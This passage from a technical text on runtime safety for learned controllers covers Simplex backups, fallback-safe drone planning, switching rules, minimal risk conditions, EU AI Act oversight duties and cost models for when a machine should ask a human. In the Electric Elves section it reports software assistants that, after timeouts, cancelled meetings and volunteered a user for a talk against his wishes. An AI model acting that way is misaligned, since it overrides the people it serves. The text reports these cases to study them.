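With more variables, the set is harder to find. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls as the backup brings the machine towards its target. Because this quantity cannot rise under the backup, a machine that starts in the region below a given value stays there. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe a search for the largest such region within the safety limits. For chemical plants, which often lack a precise model, engineers may have to map the region by experiment. Other methods divide the possible states into many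 small cells, but according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the number of cells grows very rapidly and the approximation becomes poor when there are many variables.

Foo also reproduces Sha's argument for making the backup simple. Sha assumes that a program's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on developing it. Suppose a team that puts all its effort into one complex controller has a 90% chance of that controller working throughout a mission. If the team splits its effort among three equally complex versions that vote, each has only a 73% chance, and the majority is right 82% of the time. If it instead puts half its effort into the complex controller and half into a backup one-tenth as complex, the controller has an 81% chance, the backup has a 98% chance, and at least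 one of them works 99.6% of the time. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the monitor always picks a working controller. Sha acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states where the secondary one can fly it stably. The normal controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over from the pilot and performing a fixed manoeuvre, which rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

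Requiring the backup to be verified in advance rules out some capable controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

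### Keeping a safe plan within reach

The Simplex monitor relies on the state of the machine. If a camera network supplies part of that state, the monitor may lose it just when it needs to switch controllers. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, whose method of setting an alarm threshold appeared in the section on alarms, address this problem with their fallback-safe controller.

Their example is a delivery drone that uses a camera network to find its way around a city. If the network fails, the drone could land at once, but there may be a road or trees below. It needs to reach a field or another safe place without its camera. The method works as follows:

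1. The engineers define a recovery region, a set of states in which the drone can remain safely using only its reliable sensors. Standing in a field is one such state, because a drone on the ground does not need to detect obstacles.
2. They choose the largest position error that the controller can tolerate while the network is working normally.
3. In every cycle, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only the reliable sensors and must reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps. It must remain safe for any wind up to a set strength and any tolerated position error.
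4. Both plans must begin with the same action, and the drone carries out only this action before the controller plans again.
5. When the alarm goes off, the drone follows the fallback plan from the cycle before and stays in the recovery region once it arrives.

After the drone carries out the shared action, the rest of the old fallback plan still leads to safety, so at least one safe plan exists in the next cycle, and the same reasoning applies in each later cycle. If the preferred action would make every fallback impossible, the controller has to choose a different action, usually one that is slower or follows a different route.

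The warehouse vehicle could use the same constraint at the forklift crossing, where the recovery regions are the aisle before the lane and the aisle beyond it. The lane is 4 m wide and the vehicle is 2 m long, so to cross without its camera, the vehicle must first check that the 6 m beyond the near edge of the lane are clear. If its ultrasonic sensor has a range of 7 m, it can only check this once it is 1 m from the lane. Until then it must still be able to stop before the lane, which limits its speed at that point to about 1.4 m/s. It can then speed up, and the traffic light holds the forklifts back while it crosses.

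Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone first tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect alarm. In one test, the drone's vision failed as it came in to land. The fallback-safe controller broke off the landing and flew the drone away, while a standard controller that planned only the landing crashed it. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone, kept a landing place on the near side within reach, and switched to one on the far side as soon as the drone could get there. When a controller looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

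The test of the whole system used the simulated taxiing aircraft described earlier. Engineers had trained its network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The controller tolerated errors of 1.3 m in the distance from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading. With the share of missed failures limited to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left the runway.

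The limit on missed failures leads to a guarantee for the whole run. If n is the number of recorded failures used for calibration and δ is the chosen risk, then

chance of a safe run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

where D measures how much the failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 4% and no such difference, a run is safe with a probability of at least 95%. There is no corresponding limit on false alarms, and a monitor that stopped every run at once would meet the guarantee too. The low false-alarm rate in the tests was a measured result.

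The guarantee also assumes that the remaining sensors are always accurate, that disturbances stay within their limits, and that a fallback plan exists at the start. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineers recorded their calibration runs with this controller and a supervisor that had access to the true errors. Otherwise, a tight limit on D requires further assumptions.

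The alarm must also come no later than the first estimate with an intolerable error. The warehouse vehicle's alarm comes three cycles after that estimate, so its controller would have to store an older plan, much like a held speed, and keep it feasible for those three cycles.

### Waiting for a slower reasoner

Sometimes several fallbacks are available and the system needs time to choose. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, splits the work between two models. A small, fast model compares each scene with scenes from earlier normal operation. If the scene is unlike all of them, the system sends a description to a large language model, which decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of its fallbacks. Only this slower model can judge whether an unfamiliar object is harmless.

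The controller assumes that the slower model answers within K time steps. Before an alarm, it keeps at least one fallback plan available and requires all available fallback plans to share the same first K actions. When the alarm goes off, the drone begins these shared actions and, in practice, slows down. Every fallback available at that moment remains available until the answer arrives.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback chosen by the language model every time. The earlier fallback-safe controller, which did not allow for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of cases, and a controller that planned a recovery only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. These figures do not measure whether the model chose the right fallback. In a separate test with descriptions of unusual scenes, the best language model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, recognised 89% of the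 hazards and raised false alarms in 10% of harmless cases.

The simulation allowed 1.5 s for an answer. On the hardware used for a real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 s on average (standard deviation 0.85 s) and GPT-4 took 18.9 s. Newer models may be faster, but K has to cover the slowest answer, which can also depend on the network connection. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues left what to do after a timeout to future work. A simple rule would be to choose one of the plans in advance and follow it if no answer arrives within K steps.

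The longer the warehouse vehicle might have to wait, the slower it must drive. With 6 m of clear aisle, it can wait 1.5 s at its full speed of 2 m/s and still stop in time. If the wait could last 5.7 s (three standard deviations above GPT-3.5's average), it would have to drive at less than 1 m/s. For a human operator who might take 30 s, the limit is 0.2 m/s, which is little better than stopping.

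The fast detector can be fairly sensitive because a false alarm only makes the drone slow down for a few seconds. In their experiments, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal scenes would exceed it. But at ten scenes a second, this could mean a false alarm every two seconds, and the drone would spend most of its time waiting for answers.

Another option is to list possible hazards in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that plans a path to a safe destination while avoiding the regions associated with each listed hazard. The planner can record which hazard ruled out which fallback, which would help engineers find places where a machine regularly has no safe way out. The method can miss hazards that aren't on the list, such as the clear film that nobody in the warehouse had thought of.

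### Switching back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. The fallback-safe controller cannot return to normal operation either. This is reasonable for a drone that has landed in a field after a failure, but if the warehouse vehicle worked this way, someone would have to restart it after every false alarm.

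Returning control to the learned camera network as soon as the state is recoverable again causes a different problem, rapid switching between controllers. Suppose a tug drives ahead of the vehicle at 1 m/s, carrying a pallet wrapped in clear film. The network does not detect the pallet and commands 2 m/s. When the gap falls below 1.9 m, the backup brakes. After about two cycles of braking, the vehicle is slow enough for the switching rule to return control to the network, which accelerates the vehicle until the backup brakes again. This repeats several times a second. In some systems, such rapid switching makes the motion unstable even though each controller is stable by itself.

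One remedy is to use separate thresholds. The backup might take over when the gap is 1.9 m but return control only when the gap is 1 m larger than the switching rule requires. Sensor noise and small changes in speed then no longer cause a switch. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in control. Neither remedy helps the camera network detect the film, so behind the tug the vehicle would still alternate between its controllers, only more slowly. The engineers could add a rule that keeps the vehicle on its backup after the third switch within a minute, until someone has looked at the cause.

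In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated a dwell time for a delivery robot. The robot follows a path along a 2 m wide pavement and must stay within 1 m of the path. Its backup is a simple path-following program limited to 0.5 m/s. They simulated this backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, and counted the robot as stable once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 s.

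In the region where the backup always succeeded, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. It can move 0.05 m in one control cycle, so the backup takes over at 0.631 m, or earlier if the robot is pointing too far away from the path. The slowest recovery took 12.45 s, which became the dwell time.

The researchers then ran each controller 30 times on a curved track and 30 times on a square one. They included a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short:

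| Controller | Curved track: largest deviation | Average speed | Square track: largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.20 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fully trained, no backup | 0.23 m | 0.54 m/s | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained, with backup | 0.19 m | 0.54 m/s | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained, no backup | 2.88 m | 0.78 m/s | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
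| Undertrained, with backup | 0.59 m | 0.59 m/s | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

With the backup, both learned controllers stayed within the 1 m limit, but the undertrained one strayed 0.94 m on the square track, well beyond the calculated 0.681 m. A recoverable set based on simulations holds only for the situations simulated, and the random paths had not covered such sharp corners.

The learned controller also added little. On the curved track it was about 9% faster than the backup alone. On the square track it was no faster and strayed further. The 12.45 s dwell time probably explains much of this, since the robot covers about 6 m in that time at 0.5 m/s, and the sides of the square track are only 7.5 m and 10 m long. Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time, which allows some quick returns as long as the average interval between switches is long enough, but requires stricter monitoring.

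*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) points out that suddenly switching controllers may disturb devices such as pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes. It proposes a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs, with gradually changing weights. Averaging suits quantities such as speed but can be dangerous for steering, because if one controller steers left around a pallet and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it.

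The system also needs some evidence that the learned component is working again before returning control to it. The component can keep running in the background, like the cloud programs in the previous section, while the monitor compares its predictions with readings from the other sensors. Phan and colleagues retrain the network during operation after it produces an unsafe command, so that the same situation is less likely to cause another switch to the fallback controller. They tested this on systems including a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas.

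### Causes that disable both controllers

A backup is useless if it fails from the same cause as the main system. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. If the network and the simple controller share the warehouse vehicle's only processor, and the network uses all the processor's capacity, the brake command may never reach the motor controller. The Boeing 777 guards against hardware faults with three parallel control channels, each with processors from three different manufacturers.

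It is harder to give components separate surroundings than separate hardware. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) describes a vehicle that checks its path with several components, one after another. Each component that finds the path clear also reports the probability that it is wrong. The vehicle multiplies these probabilities and drives on once the product is low enough. If this has not happened by a deadline, an emergency controller takes over and might stop the vehicle.

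If two components have error probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the product is 10⁻⁷. Suppose thick dust blinds both sensors in one in 100,000 checks, and both components then report a clear path. The true error probability is then at least 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the product. Baruah and colleagues describe multiplication as an assumption suited to independent components, and note that the right way to combine the probabilities depends on the application.

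The monitor can also fail at the same time as the model. The National Academies discuss a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, and that uses computer vision to check for fog. If this check relies on machine learning, it makes errors of its own, and fog may impair both the check and the network it is meant to protect.

Engineers can look for such causes by listing everything the two controllers share, such as the power supply and the dust in the air, and asking how each could make both fail. To handle a loss of power, many industrial vehicles have brakes that are applied by springs and released by electric current. If the power fails, the springs stop the vehicle wherever it is, without any software.

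### When stopping is not safe

A safe state is a condition that the system can stay in without unacceptable risk. Standing still in the forklift lane does not qualify, and a drone cannot safely stop its motors in the air. Even the simulated aircraft's fallback, braking to a halt on the runway, would be dangerous if another aircraft were about to land.

For road vehicles, the corresponding term is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition. A driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the automated system may rely on a person in the vehicle to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

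The remaining risk can still be large even though it is called "minimal". The car may stop in its lane, pull over to the hard shoulder or drive to a depot. The shoulder is usually safer if the steering still works, but if the car's sensors no longer cover the next lane, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping where it is. The definition concerns the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can do other harm, such as blocking an ambulance. The robotaxis that stood still during a power cut in San Francisco could have done this. Vehicle makers also need rules for a car that loses contact with its remote staff, because nobody can then help it move to a better place.

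The plan should therefore include a stopping place from the start. A car whose sensor readings are already in doubt may have to pull over, so it should not enter a long tunnel without a shoulder, just as the drone must not cross the road without a landing place within reach.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some of these precautions a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, intervene in the system's operation, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. In the forklift lane, a button that only cut power to the motor would not leave the system in a safe state.

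Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. They may therefore use a fallback controller to comply, but the Act does not require one. Neither article sets a response time or defines a safe state, so providers have to work these out for each product.

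These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes new vehicle-approval rules.

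## Choosing between prediction, fallback and query

After an alarm, the warehouse vehicle can follow the doubtful prediction, finish the trip on its fallback or ask an operator. The best option depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how long the operator takes to answer. Chow (1957) worked out part of this comparison for character-recognition machines that could leave a character unidentified when its identity was too uncertain.

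### Chow's reject rule

Chow assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total. The resulting rule withholds a prediction when its expected loss exceeds the cost of withholding it. In the notation of Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, slightly simplified, the expected loss of the prediction h(x) for an input x is

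R(x) = sum over y of p(y|x) · ℓ(y, h(x))

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the true answer is y, and ℓ(y, h(x)) is the loss from predicting h(x) when the answer is y. The system withholds the prediction if R(x) is greater than the loss from withholding it.

In the simplest case, a right prediction causes no loss, a wrong one causes a loss of L, and withholding a prediction leads to a fallback with a loss of F. If p is the chance that the prediction is wrong, the system should withhold it when pL > F, or p > F/L. Suppose the warehouse loses 1,000 units from a collision and 20 from using the fallback. The threshold is then 2%, so the vehicle should withhold a prediction that has a 3% chance of being wrong.

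Before rejecting a prediction, the system should look for another with a lower expected loss. In the earlier example of a pallet that sticks out of its bay, three of the vehicle's five networks predicted 2.0 m/s and two predicted 0.8 m/s. Suppose these proportions are a fair estimate of the probabilities, and the loss is 1,000 units for driving too fast and 5 units, in lost time, for driving too slowly. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 at 2.0 m/s and 0.6 × 5 = 3 at 0.8 m/s. The vehicle can therefore drive at 0.8 m/s without a fallback or a query, even though most of the networks predicted the higher speed.

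For a numerical prediction, engineers also have to decide what counts as wrong. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) use a tolerance and reject predictions that probably miss the true value by more than that. When the prediction is a safe speed, the tolerance should be much smaller for predictions that are too high than for those that are too low.

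Chow's rule needs the true probability of an error, which a monitor rarely supplies. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which it says are impossible to obtain in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The decision tree in the section on detection always reported a probability of 100%, so Chow's rule would never have rejected any of its outputs.

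Outlier inputs make this worse. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer even though it has seen similar ones, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Most classifiers learn only how the answer depends on the input, not how common the input is, so their probabilities can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. For the film-wrapped pallet, the vehicle therefore needs an estimate of p from the monitor. Engineers could produce this estimate by grouping past predictions by outlier score and measuring the error rate in each group.

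### Adding a person and a waiting time

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to rejection. When the system asks a person, the loss also depends on how long the answer takes, what the machine does in the meantime and whether the answer is right. The simple model below includes these factors, with invented numbers for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the prediction is wrong | varies |
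| L | Loss if the vehicle acts on a wrong value | 1,000 |
| F | Cost of finishing on the fallback | 20 |
| c | Cost of sending a query | 1 |
| w | Cost per second of the hold action | 0.5 or 2 |
| q | Chance that the person's answer is wrong | 0.01 |
| a | Answer rate (an average wait of 10 s) | 0.1 per second |

The vehicle has already stopped in front of the pallet, so it can wait safely. Using the prediction costs pL and the fallback costs F. If the vehicle asks and waits until a timeout T, the expected cost is

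c + w · (expected wait) + (chance of an answer) · qL + (chance of a timeout) · F

If answer times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of an answer before the timeout is P = 1 − e^(−aT), and the expected wait is P/a. The cost of asking is then

c + P · (w/a + qL) + (1 − P) · F

Without a timeout, P is 1. In a quiet aisle, where w is 0.5, the cost of asking is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, which is less than the 20 for the fallback. In a busy aisle, where the stopped vehicle holds up others and w is 2, the cost is 1 + 20 + 10 = 31. A timeout of 5 s lowers this to 24.9, and as the timeout approaches zero the cost approaches 21, which is the cost of the fallback plus that of an unanswered query. Asking is therefore worse than the fallback in the busy aisle even with a short timeout, and the vehicle should use its fallback at once.

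The chance p determines whether the vehicle should trust the prediction, but it does not affect the loss from asking or the choice between fallback and query. A very high outlier score is therefore not in itself a reason to involve a person. In the quiet aisle, the vehicle should follow the prediction if p is below 1.6% and ask if it is higher. In the busy aisle, it should follow the prediction if p is below 2% and otherwise use the fallback.

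Wrong answers account for 10 of the 16 units. If the operator were wrong 2% of the time, qL would equal F, and the fallback would have a lower expected loss than even an instant answer. Chow's rule sets the same 2% limit on the model's error probability. An operator who looks at a single blurred image from the vehicle may well be wrong more often than that, but the actual error rate has to be measured.

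The model also leaves out cases where a right answer doesn't solve the problem. If the operator correctly replies that the aisle is blocked, the vehicle still has to use its fallback and incurs F. If b is the share of answers that lead to the fallback anyway, this adds bF to the total for asking. In the quiet aisle that total is 16 + 20b, so asking is worthwhile only if b is below 20%. A query is most useful when the vehicle has probably stopped for something harmless, such as an empty plastic bag, and the operator can let the vehicle continue.

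### When to stop waiting

Suppose the vehicle has sent its query and no answer has come yet. Over the next short interval dt, waiting costs w · dt. The chance of an answer in that interval is a · dt, and an answer saves F − qL, because the vehicle then faces the risk of a wrong answer instead of the cost of the fallback. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

a · (F − qL) > w

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1, so the vehicle should keep waiting if w is 0.5 and stop if w is 2. The query cost c doesn't matter to this decision, because the vehicle has already incurred it. If w is between 0.9 and 1, the vehicle should not send a query, but if it has already sent one, it should wait for the answer.

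This inequality stays the same while the vehicle waits, because exponential answer times have a constant answer rate. If waiting is the right choice at first, it therefore remains right until an answer arrives, and a finite timeout only raises the expected loss. A timeout helps only if an answer becomes less likely or waiting becomes more harmful as time passes.

Both can easily happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator has left the desk and will not answer at all. If the operator is there, answers still take 10 s on average. As the seconds pass without an answer, it becomes more likely that nobody is there. After t seconds, the chance that somebody is at the desk is

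0.8 · e^(−0.1t) / (0.8 · e^(−0.1t) + 0.2)

This falls to one half after 13.9 s. The answer rate is then 0.05, and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which equals the loss from waiting. The vehicle should therefore stop waiting after about 14 s. Without a timeout, it would sometimes wait for an answer that never came.

| Timeout | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 19.9 |
| 10 s | 19.5 |
| 14 s | 19.4 |
| 20 s | 19.5 |
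| 30 s | 20.2 |
| 60 s | 23.0 |

Any timeout from 10 to 20 s works almost equally well, but with a 30 s timeout, asking is worse than going straight to the fallback. The chance that nobody is at the desk also reduces the advantage of asking from 4 units to 0.6 at best. It therefore helps to know how likely an answer is before the vehicle asks. A simple signal showing whether someone is logged in at the desk would remove much of the problem.

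In the other case, suppose the operator is always there, but waiting adds a loss of 0.5 per second at first, and this rate doubles every 5 s as more vehicles queue in the aisle. The vehicle should stop waiting after 5 s, when the rate reaches 1. With this timeout, the expected loss from asking is 19.8. Without a timeout, it is infinite, because the loss from a long wait grows faster than the probability of that wait shrinks.

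The inequality covers only the next moment. With a real operator, the answer rate is zero for the first few seconds, so a vehicle that followed the inequality literally would stop waiting immediately. If nobody can answer within the first 3 s and the rest of the wait averages 7 s, the average wait is still 10 s and the expected loss from asking in the quiet aisle is still 16. The vehicle must therefore compare the whole expected wait with its benefit, and can use the inequality by itself only once the answer rate has stopped rising.

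### Asking without a safe hold action

All of this assumes that the vehicle is standing still. Suppose instead that it is still driving at full speed towards the film-wrapped pallet, with 1.1 s left before it must start to brake. It sends a query and keeps following the prediction until the operator answers. About 10.4% of answers arrive in time. If the vehicle hits the pallet in all other cases, asking costs

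1 + 0.104 × 10 + 0.896 × 1,000 ≈ 898

The fallback has a loss of 20, while asking in this way would have a loss of about 92 even if the prediction had only a 10% chance of being wrong.

The vehicle could also query a human, keep driving and brake at the last moment if no answer has come. The calculated expected loss is 1 + 0.104 × 10 + 0.896 × 20 = 19.96, which is 0.04 units lower than for the fallback because the vehicle loses no time while it waits. But this reduction depends on knowing the last moment exactly. If one late stop in a thousand ended in a collision, the expected loss would rise by 0.9 units, more than twenty times the reduction.

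The better plan is to start braking and send the query at the same time, so the operator can look at the image while the vehicle stops.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

A system may have more than one person to ask, and can sometimes postpone the deadline for a decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a general way to plan sequences of these steps. They needed it for Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. Friday most often had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but did not always reply, and the other participants might already be waiting in the meeting room.

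In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time waiting with it. The researchers then added a fixed limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision. This worked better, but it still led to some embarrassing failures:

- A timeout forced one assistant to make a decision, and it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
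- Another timeout led an assistant to volunteer its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.
- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- One assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The first two failures show the danger of treating a timeout as permission to act on the model's own judgement. The assistant had asked because its judgement was poor, and waiting five minutes did not improve it. After a timeout, the system has to use a fallback that is acceptable without an answer. The warehouse vehicle has one, since it can stay out of the aisle, but for a meeting, both cancelling and leaving people to wait can cause harm.

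Scerri and colleagues describe a plan as a string of letters. H means that a human decides, A means that the agent (the software assistant) decides, and a number in brackets is a time limit. H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. D stands for an action that changes the arrangements to gain time, such as postponing the meeting. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and finally makes the decision itself. The earlier systems they criticise could choose only between H and A, and could not change that choice later.

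The value of each plan depends on four things: the expected quality of each party's decision, the probability of an answer at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of gaining time. If the human answers at a rate described by the density g(t), the decisions have expected qualities Q_H and Q_A, and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until t, then the expected utility of H(T)A is

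∫ from 0 to T of g(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) · [Q_A − W(T)]

The vehicle's cost formula is a special case. If Q_H is −qL, Q_A is −F and W(t) is wt, this expression gives the cost of asking with a minus sign, apart from the query cost c. (In the working system, the researchers added a separate cost for contacting the user, which was higher for a phone message than for a window on a computer screen.)

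Scerri and colleagues also prove a general form of the timeout rule. The agent should eventually take back control if the expected loss from further waiting ever exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. If the chance of an answer stays constant and the loss from waiting does not accelerate, the agent should leave control with the human indefinitely, provided it was right to hand it over.

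Gaining time is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it adds. In the paper's example, it helps most when the human is moderately likely to answer. Extra time makes no difference if an answer is very unlikely, and isn't needed if one is likely to come soon. The best number of postponements depends on the problem.

The warehouse vehicle could gain time by backing into an empty bay while it waits. Suppose this move costs 2 units and lowers the cost of waiting from 2 units per second in the busy aisle to 0.1 in the bay. Asking then costs 1 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 14 units instead of 31, which is less than the fallback costs. A hold action that lowers the cost of waiting can thus make a query worthwhile even if the operator answers no faster.

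For the meetings, the researchers assumed that a user at a workstation took five minutes on average to answer, and a user with a handheld device took an hour. They also assumed that the cost of waiting grew exponentially. The model then gave these expected utilities:

| Meeting and user | A | H, no time limit | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
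| Small, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from assuming exponential growth, as in the example of the queue that doubles every 5 s. No real meeting could do so much damage, but the order of the options is plausible. Asking a short question is worth far more than deciding immediately when the user is in the office, but it gains nothing when the user is away from a large meeting, and postponing that meeting does more harm than good.

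The best plan depends on where the user is, so Friday had to revise it as the user moved. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of a problem, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each result. An algorithm then works backwards to find the best action in every state. The model of a single meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because it divided time very finely. The system can compute the best actions in advance and then look them up in a table when a decision is due. This approach would also suit a fast control loop.

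Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants postponed at least half of the delayed meetings on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, and its remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so their assistant would not postpone the meeting.

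This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers were among the users. They acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to show whether the decisions were optimal. The response times are also a thousand times too long for a vehicle with 1.1 s to spare, but the structure of the decision still applies.

Sometimes a much simpler program is enough. The researchers had one recurring decision, when to close the bidding for a presentation slot, in which conditions hardly changed from week to week. They replaced the decision process with three lines of code that followed a fixed HA plan. In tests on three recorded auctions, the decision process closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the simpler program closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. If the warehouse's aisles and operators are much the same all day, one timeout for each area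 may do nearly as well as a plan for every situation.

Scerri and colleagues also generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of them, the best plan transferred control more than once. The best plan was usually to ask the most capable decision-maker and wait if the loss from waiting grew slowly, or to give that decision-maker a brief chance to answer and then let the agent decide if it grew quickly. Longer plans were useful mainly between these extremes.

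In another test, they varied the penalty for postponing a meeting. As the penalty increased, the number of situations in which Friday asked its user first rose and then fell. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was low, because mistakes did little harm, and when it was very high, because not postponing was clearly right. Queries were most useful in the middle, where the options had similar expected values. For the vehicle too, an operator's view adds little if one option is clearly better.

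### How errors in the estimates change the decision

The most important inputs to the cost comparison are often the hardest to estimate. In the quiet aisle, asking costs 16 and the fallback costs 20. If L is 1,400 instead of 1,000, both cost 20. If L is 10,000, asking costs 106 and Chow's threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. An engineer who has never seen a collision with a pallet can't be expected to estimate its average cost to within 40%, especially if a few of the possible collisions would injure someone.

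The probabilities of rare events present the same difficulty. Suppose the operators have answered 100 test queries without a mistake. At 95% confidence, their true error rate q could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, qL is 30 and the vehicle should never ask. It takes about 300 answers without a mistake to show that q is at most 1%, and these must include enough awkward cases like the film-wrapped pallet, because approving empty aisles shows very little about an operator's reliability.

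The average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 has the same average loss as a certain loss of 20, but the warehouse may reasonably prefer the certain loss. If one collision could close the site for a week, its owner might choose the fallback even when it has a somewhat higher average loss.

The answer rate is easier to measure, because each query provides new data, but it varies with the person and the moment. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to help with a household-style task before it divides up the work. The robot relies too much on the person if the estimate is too high, and attempts steps it often fails at if the estimate is too low. In one trial, the estimate fell to 5% after the person refused twice. The robot then explained that it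 could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

An estimate that moves this fast can follow changes in an operator's mood, but it can also stop the system from asking after two unlucky refusals. The system then gets no new evidence to correct the estimate. The warehouse could avoid this by combining each operator's recent record with the long-run average. It would also have to account for queries from other vehicles, since an operator who is busy with one query takes longer to answer the next.

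Scerri and colleagues tested how sensitive their plans were to such errors. Small changes in the penalties for postponing and waiting had little effect on the best actions under the settings they used, but altered many of them under other settings. The plans were least stable when they varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. The vehicle's engineers can run a similar test by recalculating the decision with every input halved and doubled. If the preferred option stays the same, they do not need better estimates.

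A system can avoid some of these estimates by learning from past queries when asking helps. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a request policy this way to balance the workload of frequent requests against the failures that late ones cause. But past queries include few serious accidents, so a learned policy has the same difficulty with rare losses.

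### Fixed limits instead of costs

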